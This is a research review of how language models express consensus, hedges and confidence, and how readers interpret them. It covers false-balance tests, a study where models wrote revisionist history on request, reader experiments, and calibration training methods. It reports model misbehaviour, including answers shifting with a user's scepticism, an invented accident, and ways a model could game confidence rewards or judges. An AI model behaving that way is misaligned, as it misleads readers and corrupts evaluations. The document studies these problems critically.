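### Calling a settled question debated

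*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) traces false balance to the reasonable journalistic habit of reporting both sides and letting readers decide. The habit suits questions of opinion but misleads readers when one side is wrong about a fact.

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested whether three small open models drift toward false balance when a user expresses doubt about settled science. The questions covered climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Their wording stayed the same, but some came with a remark expressing concern, mild scepticism or strong scepticism. A program counted wording in the answers that asserted a consensus, hedged, or gave both sides equal weight.

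None of the models shifted toward false balance in this experiment. On climate questions, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of consensus wording nearly tripled, from 0.066 on the neutral versions to 0.185 on the strongly sceptical ones. Qwen2.5 7B's rate rose by 0.054, and Mistral 7B's hardly changed. A judge comparing pairs of Llama's answers found the answer to the sceptical user more assertive 63.6% of the time, against 50% expected by chance.

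This is reassuring about false balance, but it makes consensus claims harder to interpret. The climate science was the same in both versions, so Llama's extra consensus wording came from the user's remark.

Whether this makes the wording less informative depends on how often Llama uses it for disputed claims, which Cheon didn't test. As in the earlier example of 80 and 60, calculating the likelihood ratio requires the rates for both settled and disputed claims. If scepticism also tripled consensus wording on disputed claims, the ratio would stay the same. If it had no effect there, the ratio would triple, and the wording would be more informative for sceptical users than for anyone else.

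The pattern didn't hold everywhere. When users were strongly sceptical about vaccines, Llama used slightly less consensus wording in its rebuttals of myths. In climate conversations where the user grew more sceptical over five turns, Llama's average score for asserting facts fell by 0.38 points, while its score for correcting myths rose by 0.50. Testing a model with a single question can therefore miss changes that appear when a user keeps expressing doubt.

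History allows a broader test, because governments and political movements promote false accounts of events that scholars have documented well. Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, collected 500 such events from 45 countries and regions. For each event, they wrote a factual account and a revisionist one that denied or distorted what happened. They then asked language models to write about the events in 11 formats, including textbook passages, museum labels and social media posts.

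Three judge models decided by majority vote whether each response was closer to the factual account. The researchers first used neutral requests and then requests that told the model to adopt the revisionist version.

| Model | Non-factual, neutral request | Non-factual, revisionist request |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
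| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

The last column mostly shows that these models follow instructions. A user who requests a post defending a country against "false accusations" knows what they asked for. But other people may read the post without seeing the request, and they can't tell from an authoritative tone whether it reflects scholarship or the user's instructions.

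The judges sorted the non-factual responses to the neutral requests into four grades, one of which was for false balance, or treating the two accounts as equally valid. This grade made up 28.5% of the non-factual scores for GPT-4.1-mini and 44.7% for Grok-3-mini. Few of these models' responses were non-factual, so false balance affected only about 3% and 5% of all their responses, respectively.

Even those figures may be too high, because the grade also covered responses that neutrally followed a request for opposing viewpoints, and one of the 11 formats asked for debate arguments. The most common problem was softening or leaving out the worst facts, for example by describing a genocide as "population displacement during conflict".

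Some of the other errors had nothing to do with revisionism. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded near Kyshtym in the Soviet Union and spread radiation across the Urals. When the researchers asked for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident that year, without naming it, one model invented a dam failure.

No historians helped write the accounts or judge the responses. The three judges gave exactly the same grade only 59% of the time, so the split between false balance and softening is rough. The simpler decision about which account a response resembled is more reliable. On a sample of 30 responses, the judges' majority matched the majority of five human raters 86% of the time.

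### How to audit consensus claims directly

To audit this directly, researchers would ask models ordinary questions in several fields, such as why the Great Depression lasted so long. They would not ask for epistemic markers, because they want to study the ones a model uses unprompted. They would divide the answers into separate claims and sample some with a consensus marker and some without, matched by subject and type of answer. Then they would remove the markers, so that "Economic historians generally agree that the tariff worsened the Depression" became "The tariff worsened the Depression".

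A panel of specialists would say whether they accept each claim, without knowing which claims originally had the phrase. They should give their own opinions, as in Whaples's survey, rather than guess what their colleagues think. The researchers would decide in advance what share of the panel must accept a claim for it to count as settled, perhaps 80%, and then check whether a stricter cut-off changes the result.

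The panel can't be too small. If 80% of a profession accepts a claim, the share who accept it in a random panel of 20 people will fall between 65% and 95% about 19 times in 20. Small panels would therefore put some claims on the wrong side of the cut-off, and these errors tend to push the measured likelihood ratio toward 1.

Calculating the ratio also takes some care. Consensus claims are probably rare, so the researchers would have to sample them more heavily than plain claims. Counting directly from that sample would give the wrong answer. They can correct for this with

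likelihood ratio = (odds that a claim with the phrase is settled) / (odds that any claim is settled).

Suppose that a model attaches the phrase to 5% of its claims, and the researchers sample 200 claims with it and 200 without. The specialists' answers show that 160 of the marked claims (80%) and 120 of the unmarked ones (60%) are settled. The share of all the model's claims that are settled is then

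0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 60% = 61%,

and the likelihood ratio is (80/20) / (61/39), or about 2.6. Using the 400 sampled claims as if they were typical would give only 1.7.

With 400 claims, the margin of error would run from about 1.7 to 3.9, which is narrow enough to show that the phrase carries some information. But if the researchers spread those claims evenly over five fields, the range for each field would be roughly 1 to 7, too wide to show whether the phrase is informative there. They would need several hundred claims per field to find out.

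Separate figures for each field are worth the extra effort because a model might use consensus claims well in climate science, where the IPCC publishes graded findings, and badly in economic history. A combined figure could also look good just because the model makes these claims more often in fields where more is settled.

Researchers could use the same panel to test for false balance by computing a likelihood ratio for "historians disagree", comparing how often the phrase appears on disputed claims and on settled ones. They could also repeat each question with a sceptical remark, as in Cheon's experiment, but include the disputed claims that experiment left out. This would show whether a user's doubt makes the model's claims of consensus more informative or only more emphatic.

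## How do readers interpret and act on these phrases?

An inaccurate marker misleads readers only if it changes what they believe or do. Most experiments have tested hedges and boosters. They show that readers respond to the wording, mainly by relying less on hedged answers, even when the hedges are unrelated to accuracy. Researchers know much less about how readers respond to a chatbot's consensus claims.

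### Readers treat a plain answer as a confident one

For *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues built a game in which an AI agent called Marvin answered questions about the capitals of little-known countries. The 25 American participants saw each question and only the start of Marvin's answer, such as "I think it's...". With little but this wording to go on, they chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later.

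Participants relied on nearly 90% of answers with boosters and about 10% of those with hedges. They also relied on nearly 90% of plain answers, such as "The answer is...", so boosters barely increased reliance. Models rarely hedge unless prompted to, so most of their answers get this trust by default. A consensus claim may likewise add little to a reader's immediate trust, because readers already rely on most plain statements.

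Three more groups of 25 played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether Marvin had been right. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong.

For the first group, Marvin used boosters only for right answers and hedges only for wrong ones. Participants learned the pattern after about 20 rounds and chose correctly 97% of the time overall. For the second group, Marvin gave five wrong answers with boosters during the first 20 rounds, then used boosters and hedges accurately after that. These participants chose correctly 76% of the time in the misleading rounds and only 86% of the time in the accurate ones. For the third group, Marvin hedged five right answers early on. Participants chose correctly 66% of the time at first but recovered to 98%.

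False boosters therefore did more lasting damage than needless hedges. The scoring could partly explain this, because participants lost a point when they believed a false booster but lost nothing when they looked up a correct answer that was hedged.

In the early rounds, the second group accepted 81% of answers with boosters, though only 66% were correct. Zhou and colleagues say that the group relied on boosters too heavily. But relying on an answer that is right two-thirds of the time gains a third of a point on average, and looking it up gains nothing, so the best strategy was to rely on every one. The participants lost points because the wording was inaccurate, and reading it more carefully wouldn't have helped.

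The groups were small. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude careless ones, so ordinary readers may learn more slowly. Chatbot users also rarely find out after each answer whether it was right.

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, compared two kinds of hedge in an experiment with 404 people in the United States. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source, including a web search.

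Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. One group saw only answers without hedges. The other two saw hedges on a random half of the answers, written in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). The fourth group worked without the AI.

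| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges on half | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – | – |

The 58.4% in the last row is how often people who never saw the AI's answers reached the same ones on their own.

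All four differences between the first-person group and the plain group were statistically significant. The impersonal hedges had weaker, nonsignificant effects on agreement, accuracy and confidence. When the two hedging groups were compared directly, they differed significantly only in willingness to use the system, so the evidence is thin for Kim and colleagues' conclusion that first-person wording works better.

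Comparing individual answers even suggests the opposite. Within the impersonal group, participants agreed with 84.7% of plain answers and 70.9% of hedged ones, a significant drop. Within the first-person group, agreement fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, a drop that was not significant. One possible explanation is that "I'm not sure" lowered people's trust in the whole system, including its plain answers, while "It's not clear" mainly affected the answer it came with.

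The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so the hedges did not indicate which answers were right. They still improved accuracy, because people who saw only plain answers believed too many wrong ones. On the four questions the AI got wrong, these people answered 33.0% correctly, compared with 64.7% for the group without the AI.

Adding hedges at random may also make users of a fairly reliable chatbot less accurate. An impersonal hedge raised participants' accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 12 points when the AI was right. By those figures, random impersonal hedges would lower users' overall accuracy with any system that is right more than about 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, the threshold is about 74%. These are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis, and people might respond differently to a more accurate system.

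### From hedges to consensus claims

None of the phrases in this experiment was a consensus claim. "It's not clear" comes closest because it describes the state of knowledge rather than the speaker's confidence, and some readers seem to have noticed the difference. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the AI expressed uncertainty, 51.5% of the impersonal group mentioned conflicting or unreliable information or a hard question, compared with 41.3% of the first-person group. Only 7.4% of the impersonal group cited the AI's limitations, compared with 20.7% of the first-person group.

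A reader might likewise take "historians generally agree" as information about historians, and so not think to question the chatbot that produced it. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't test it. Its finding that impersonal doubts had weak effects also may not apply to impersonal assurances.

In a 2015 study of consensus claims from human sources, Myers and colleagues reported that Americans gave higher estimates of climate scientists' agreement after reading a numerical statement of it than after reading a verbal one. If the same holds for chatbots, an accurate survey figure would correct a reader's view of expert opinion better than "scientists generally agree", but an invented figure could also mislead more.

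Researchers could show people one of three versions of a chatbot's paragraph about the Smoot-Hawley tariff. The versions would be identical except that one would state a claim plainly, one would attach "economic historians generally agree" to it, and one would attach a survey result. The researchers could then ask readers how many historians they think accept the claim, whether they think it is true, and whether they would check it.

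### Do a few hedges make the other claims look checked?

If a chatbot hedges some claims, readers may assume it has checked the rest. One participant in the medical experiment wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

None of the experiments described here was designed to test this risk, but the medical data allow a rough check. The table compares how people treated plain answers when the AI never hedged and when it hedged half of its other answers.

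| | No hedges anywhere | First-person hedges elsewhere | Impersonal hedges elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with all plain answers | 80.9% | 79.5% | 84.7% |
| Agreement with wrong plain answers | 67.0% | 56.4% | 67.2% |
| Agreement with right plain answers | 88.5% | 92.2% | 94.8% |
| Confidence in plain answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.95 |

If hedging some answers made the unhedged ones seem more credible than they were, people in the hedging groups should have agreed with wrong unhedged answers more often than people in the group with no hedges. The impersonal group agreed at almost the same rate, and the first-person group agreed less often. But Kim and colleagues didn't test these differences, and the estimates are uncertain by several percentage points, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Half of the answers also had hedges, and a chatbot that hedges only one claim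 in twenty may give a stronger impression that it has checked the rest.

Greater trust in unhedged answers is sometimes justified. When Marvin's wording was accurate, participants' reliance on boosters rose from 94% to 99% as they learned the pattern. The trust becomes dangerous when a chatbot hedges some of its errors and states others plainly. Researchers could test for this by giving two groups the same wrong, unhedged answers, mixing in hedged answers for only one group, and comparing how often each group believes the unhedged ones.

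### What the explanation leaves out

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in them. Across two experiments, 301 Americans saw questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers estimated the model's confidence from its token probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability of its chosen option. For short trivia answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

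They then measured how well each set of estimates separated right answers from wrong ones:

AUC = (pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer).

Suppose a reader rates two right answers at 90% and 60%, and two wrong answers at 70% and 50%. There are four ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher rating in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5.

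| Model | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

These models are old, and the researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the figures don't describe everyday use. But in all three cases, the model's probabilities contained information about its accuracy that its ordinary explanations didn't convey. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

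In the second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers were more confident when the wording expressed more certainty, and also when the explanation was longer. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, compared with nine for a bare statement of the answer and its certainty. The extra length did not help readers distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, a difference that could be due to chance. A reader may therefore trust a long account of the Great Depression partly because it is long, whatever markers it contains.

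To estimate the benefit of accurate wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the explanation's wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

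In the medical experiment, by contrast, people could search the web, and hedges improved their accuracy. Knowing that an answer is doubtful seems to help mainly when the reader has a way to find a better one.

A model's own confidence is also an imperfect guide to which of its answers are wrong, so even a reader who understands every hedge perfectly will sometimes be misled. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* reports that, across the literature, models' AUC for separating correct from incorrect answers mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one example it gives, a model would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

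### One word, many probabilities

A model's phrase can be reasonable and still mislead, because readers attach different probabilities to it. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, showed 94 Americans sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today". Participants estimated the probability Sonia had in mind, in steps of five percentage points.

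The most common answers for the 14 phrases tested rose in a sensible order, from the least certain phrase to the most certain. But two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer only about 18% of the time. Even someone who gave the most common answer for every phrase would have matched other participants only about 28% of the time.

Readers can misinterpret likelihood terms even when those terms have official definitions. In a 2014 study covering 24 countries, Budescu and colleagues found that the public took the IPCC's defined terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range next to each term brought readers closer to the official meaning.

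"Historians generally agree" doesn't have even an official definition, so the same phrase could inform one reader correctly and mislead another.

### Hedges in other languages

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models on the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in five languages, prompting them to include an epistemic marker in every answer. Hedges made up 59% of GPT-4o's markers in Japanese, while boosters made up 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin.

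This pattern broadly matches what linguists have found about speakers of these languages. But the prompts may have contributed to it, because they included sample phrases written by speakers of each language.

The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people for each language paired with English and had them decide whether to rely on the start of an answer, as in the Marvin game. They left out Mandarin because the models generally did not produce hedges in it.

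| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers with boosters that readers relied on | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Share of GPT-4o's answers with boosters that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Chance that a reader relies on a wrong answer, given a booster | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The last row is the product of the first two. The English reliance rate of 66% is well below the nearly 90% in the earlier game, which suggests that these rates depend heavily on the participants and the phrases.

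Participants relied more on answers with any kind of marker, including hedges, in Japanese than they did in English. If speakers of a language hedge routinely, a hedge is weaker evidence of doubt, so readers have good reason to discount it. A developer who tuned a chatbot's hedges for English readers would therefore overestimate how much doubt the translated hedges conveyed in Japanese.

Rathi and colleagues conclude that the extra hedges in Japanese don't protect readers from relying on wrong answers. The last row of the table can't establish this, because it covers only answers with boosters and ignores how common those answers are. In English, boosters appeared in 42% of answers, so readers would rely on a wrong answer with a booster in about 3.1% of all cases. In Japanese, boosters appeared in at most 41% of answers, so the equivalent figure is at most 4.8% and could be higher or lower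 than in English.

Differences in the models' accuracy also affect the comparison. Llama 3.1 8B was wrong 77% of the time when it used boosters in German. But it got only 23% of all the German questions right, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, so it performed poorly regardless of its wording.

### Models as readers

Researchers often use a language model to judge how certain a sentence sounds, so it matters whether models interpret these phrases as people do. Belem and colleagues gave ten models the same task as their human participants. Seven matched the typical human response better than individual participants did. This is partly because the scoring rewards the most common answer, which favors models because their answers vary less than people's. Still, the seven models' answers were clearly a reasonable guide to what the phrases mean to people in general.

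The models matched human responses less closely when they could tell whether the statement was true. If Sonia believes it is likely that Lima is the capital of Peru, a reader should infer the same confidence as if she had named the wrong city. But the six models that best matched human responses gave probabilities that were 7.0 percentage points lower, on average, for false statements than for true ones with the same phrases, while the difference was much smaller for people. The models' gap was about six points for "uncertain" but 49.5 points for "possible".

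The bias can also affect how a model reports scientific opinion. In June 2024, the researchers asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two similar passages, each reporting that scientists believed a claim was "probable". For the claim that humans are the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it. For the claim that early vaccination increases the chance of autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link". The passages expressed the same degree of confidence, though the second headline may be wiser given what is known about vaccines.

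A judge with this bias could make a model look more faithful than it is. Suppose a model attaches "possibly" to a true claim in which its confidence is 0.9 and to a false claim in which its confidence is 0.3. An unbiased judge might give both sentences a decisiveness of 0.5, so the gaps between decisiveness and confidence would be 0.4 and 0.2, and the faithfulness score would be 0.70. If the judge instead scored the true claim at 0.75 and the false one at 0.25, a difference close to the one found for "possible", the gaps would be 0.15 and 0.05 and the faithfulness score would be 0.90, even though the model used the same word both times. With the average bias of seven points, the score would rise only to about 0.74.

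Newer judge models may be less biased, and asking a judge to score decisiveness is different from asking it what Sonia believes. Researchers can check a judge by giving it true and false claims worded the same way. They can also hide the claim, so the judge scores "It is possible that X" without seeing what X is.

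## Can models be made to use these phrases accurately?

Researchers have tried to make models' epistemic markers more accurate through better instructions, further training, and editing answers afterwards. All three have made hedges match a model's confidence or accuracy more closely, and training has produced the largest gains. But the tests used factual questions, mathematics and reading tasks, so they are weak evidence about claims of consensus. For those claims, citing a source that readers can check may be more useful than choosing a better phrase.

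### Telling a model to reflect on its confidence

*MetaFaith* measured how poorly models hedge and proposed a remedy that requires no training. The researchers wrote a master prompt that has a strong model, either GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write instructions for other models. A developer gives a model one of these instructions as a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before every question. Some of the instructions tell the model to reflect on its confidence before it answers. Others describe it as an agent with high "metacognitive sensitivity", meaning that it can tell how reliable its own thinking is. The most successful kind adds examples of hedges to that description.

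Across 14 models and ten sets of questions, faithfulness scores rose by up to 61%. The largest rise in any model's average score was 0.30 compared with no instruction, and 0.24 compared with a short request to express uncertainty. Human raters preferred the new answers to those produced by the short request 83% of the time. Because the short request also asked for uncertainty, this figure doesn't show that people prefer hedged answers to plain ones.

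To test whether the talk of self-awareness mattered, the researchers removed it and kept the example hedges. The table gives the scores on PopQA, the set about obscure people and works, for instructions written by GPT-4o.

| Model | Short request | Examples of hedges only | Examples and self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
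| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The examples alone account for about half of Gemini's gain and most of the gain for the other three models. Describing a model as self-aware adds 0.03 to 0.07.

A model that attached the same half-certain phrase to every claim would also score 0.75, the best score in the table. A higher score could therefore mean that a model hedges more often without using hedges more accurately.

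*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* offers some support for this suspicion. It tested a metacognitive prompt on four models and found that their phrases became harder to tell apart by the models' internal confidence. The dispersion of confidence across phrases fell from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it also fell for both Qwen3 models.

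The prompt didn't stabilise the phrases' meanings either. When a phrase's internal confidence on one set of questions was used as a prediction for another set, the error was slightly higher with the prompt for three models and unchanged for Llama. These figures don't support the suggestion, in the paper's discussion of its limitations, that such prompts can "somewhat improve" the results.

### Rewarding text that helps a reader forecast

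Band, Li and colleagues took a different approach in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), where the reward depends on what a reader can predict after reading the text. The model writes a passage that includes statements of confidence, such as an estimated 30% chance that something is true. A simulated reader, which is another language model, uses the passage to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The main part of the reward is

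reward = log(probability the reader gives to the correct answer).

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model's preferred answer to questions like it is right 70% of the time. If the passage leads the reader to give that answer a probability of 70%, the average reward is 0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.3 × log 0.3, or −0.61. If it leads the reader to 99%, the average is −1.39, and if it leaves the reader at 50%, the average is −0.69. The model therefore gets the most reward by conveying the true rate, and less if it conveys too much or too little confidence.

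The researchers reported that Llama 2 7B trained this way was better calibrated than models trained for factual accuracy, and similarly accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to writing biographies, a task absent from the training.

The method requires questions with known answers and a simulated reader that interprets phrases as people do. If the simulated reader treats "probably" as 90% and people take it to mean 70%, training will teach the model to use the word in a way that misleads them.

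### Training on the model's own consistency

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues introduced Faithful Uncertainty Tuning in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express Their Uncertainty* (2025). The method doesn't need an answer key. They collect several of the model's answers to each question, measure how well the answers agree, and insert a hedge that suits the level of agreement. They then train the model to predict these hedged answers, just as it learned to predict human writing in pretraining, without a separate reward.

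A newer method, which Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, describe, starts with numbers and adds the words later. The model learns to follow each sentence of its answer with a confidence from 0 to 1. For each practice question it writes 32 answers, and each answer receives

reward = 12 × faithfulness + calibration + accuracy + 3 × format.

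To score faithfulness, the researchers calculate 1 − (stated confidence − intrinsic confidence)² for each sentence and average the results. They estimate intrinsic confidence by comparing the sentence with the model's other answers. Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and calibration is 1 − (average stated confidence − accuracy)². The format score rewards correct layout. Training makes an answer more probable if its reward is above the average for the 32 answers, and less probable if it is below.

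The metacognitive part is a further question to the model about how well its stated confidence matches its real confidence. The model replies with a prediction from 0 to 1. The researchers compare the prediction with the share of sentences in which the two confidences really were within 0.10 of each other:

Z = 1 − (predicted match − actual match)².

They multiply an answer's faithfulness credit by 1 + Z if its faithfulness is above average, and leave other answers' credit unchanged. They warn that rewarding good predictions directly could backfire, because a model could state the wrong confidence every time, correctly predict a poor match, and still earn the reward.

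Suppose an answer has two sentences with stated confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and the model's intrinsic confidence in them is 0.85 and 0.3. Faithfulness is the average of 0.9975 and 0.91, or about 0.95. Only the first sentence's stated confidence is within 0.10 of the model's intrinsic confidence, so the actual match is 0.5. If the model predicts a match of 0.6, Z is 0.99. If it predicts a perfect match, Z is 0.75.

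After training, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, converts the numbers into hedges and can adapt them to a particular audience. The next table compares the methods on ten question sets, using a revised faithfulness score that covers only the range of confidence each model shows.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3 8B: faithfulness | Qwen3 8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
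| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| *MetaFaith* instruction | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without Z | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| With Z, confidence as numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| With Z, confidence as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

It is hard to score above 0.80 by attaching the same phrase to every answer, at least when a model's confidence covers the whole range. On PopQA, the stated numbers also matched the model's confidence at every level, including the low levels where the original models did badly. Much larger models scored lower even with a metacognitive prompt, with GPT-5 at 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.70. These results are the best evidence so far that training can make a model's wording match its confidence.

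The case for the metacognitive part is weaker. Liu and colleagues report that it improves on standard reinforcement learning by up to 63%, but that figure is for Qwen, and the improvement for Llama was 9%. The Qwen model given standard training scored below the original model. They found that standard training often led models to produce gibberish, which may explain part of the gap.

Z also has a limited effect. In the worked example, a poor self-judgement multiplies the credit by 1.75 and a good one by 1.99. Most of the benefit could come from giving extra weight to faithful answers, however well the model judges them. When the researchers replaced the squared gap with the plain gap, which penalises poor self-judgement more heavily, Llama's score fell to 0.77, no better than without Z. A training run with the multiplier fixed at 2 would help show whether the benefit comes from the extra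 weight or from the self-judgement.

Llama's starting point is also uncertain. Its ten original scores are identical to those *MetaFaith* reported for the same model with the best hedging instruction and the older scoring formula. They may have been taken from that study rather than measured again, which would make the comparison with the original model less exact.

### Does the training transfer?

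The researchers first fine-tuned each model on about 200 questions from each of the ten sets, using examples that included the correct confidence for every sentence. They then used only PopQA questions for the reinforcement learning, and the gains appeared on all ten sets. Because the models had already seen the other tasks during fine-tuning, these gains are weaker evidence of transfer than they would otherwise be.

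The researchers also ran the method without this first stage, which is a better test of transfer. Llama still scored about 0.80, so most of its improvement transferred from PopQA. Qwen averaged 0.69, which is well above its original 0.54 but below the 0.83 it reached with the first stage, so about half of its gain depended on having seen examples of the other tasks.

Eikema and colleagues' results don't fit their description of Faithful Uncertainty Tuning as effective mainly on questions like those it was trained on. Llama's score rose by 0.09 on PopQA, the training set, and by 0.15 on competition mathematics. Qwen gained only 0.04 on PopQA and more on most other sets, though it got worse on SimpleQA's hard factual questions. The more serious problem in this comparison is that Qwen's accuracy fell by 17 points, although the method was designed to leave a model's answers unchanged.

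Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computing power. Each run used six GPUs, and the finished system needs a second model to reword its answers. A *MetaFaith* instruction, by contrast, takes minutes to add and works on models whose parameters are private.

### Rewriting an answer with a distribution

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* describes a method that edits a model's text without changing the model. The goal is for "probably" to appear on claims that are right about as often as readers expect when they see the word.

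Most methods give a phrase a single number, such as 0.7. That number can't distinguish a phrase that everyone reads as about 70% from one that some people read as 40% and others as 95%. The second phrase is riskier, because many readers will get the wrong message even if the average is right. The paper therefore represents a phrase as a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β:

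average reading = α / (α + β), concentration = α + β.

A high concentration means readers mostly agree. For example, Beta(14, 6) and Beta(1.4, 0.6) both have an average of 0.7. Readings typically fall within 0.10 of that average in the first, but are spread over most of the range in the second, which has a standard deviation of 0.26.

Here is how the method would edit "The tariff certainly worsened the Depression", with invented numbers. Model judges rate how confident the sentence sounds, and their ratings fit Beta(18, 2), an average of 0.9. The system then corrects the average with a formula fitted to earlier answers that were marked right or wrong:

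log-odds of corrected average = w × log-odds of original average + b.

If the model's confident answers have usually been overconfident, the fit might give w = 1 and b = −1.35, which lowers 0.9 to 0.7. The concentration stays at 20, because an answer key can't show how much readers should agree. The new target is Beta(14, 6).

The system next searches a list of hedges, each with its own Beta distribution. It shortlists those with an average near 0.7 and picks the ones whose distributions are closest to the target. If "probably" has the distribution Beta(14, 6) and "there's a fair chance" has Beta(1.4, 0.6), it chooses "probably". A language model then rewrites the sentence as "The tariff probably worsened the Depression."

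Because language models rated the hedges, the concentration of ratings reflects agreement among models. Models' readings of these phrases vary less than people's, so the method probably overestimates how much human readers will agree.

Across five models and three sets of questions, the method improved calibration by up to 58% and a new measure called Faithfulness Divergence by up to 66%. Despite its name, the new measure compares wording with the truth, not with the model's confidence. It adds 1 to α if the claim turns out to be right, or to β if it turns out to be wrong, and calculates

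divergence = (α + β) × KL(updated distribution, original distribution),

where KL measures how much the distribution has changed. A low value means the outcome was unsurprising. If the claim about the tariff were wrong, "certainly" would score 4.1 and "probably" 1.1. If it were right, they would score 0.05 and 0.21.

This measure favours underconfidence. If a group of claims is right 90% of the time, wording that readers take to mean 90%, Beta(18, 2), has an average divergence of 0.46. Wording they take to mean 75%, Beta(15, 5), gets a better score of 0.29, even though it understates the claims' reliability. The method doesn't train on this measure, so this bias doesn't lead it to hedge too much, but the calibration figure is the safer guide to how well the method works.

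Both figures are best cases, measured on questions like those used to fit the correction. A correction fitted to general knowledge could be wrong for law, since the accuracy of a model's phrases varies by subject.

### What a better score leaves out

Apart from the format scores, these methods target either the model's consistency or the correctness of its answers, and none targets expert opinion. A model that wrote "Economic historians generally agree that the New Deal prolonged the Depression" on every attempt would get a perfect faithfulness score, even though Whaples's survey contradicts the claim. An accuracy target would catch the error only if the answer key covered historians' opinions.

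Editing can introduce errors. Liu and colleagues instruct Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to remove any existing expressions of uncertainty before adding new hedges, while keeping all factual content. In "Some economic historians think the New Deal prolonged the Depression", the first four words could count as a hedge or as factual content. If Gemini treats them as a hedge, it might write "The New Deal possibly prolonged the Depression", which expresses the model's uncertainty instead of reporting what some historians think.

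The scores also depend on model judges. *MetaFaith* compared several, and even the one it chose matched human ratings only moderately well. The more closely a developer tunes a system to such a judge, the more likely the system is to learn wording that only the judge rates as well calibrated.

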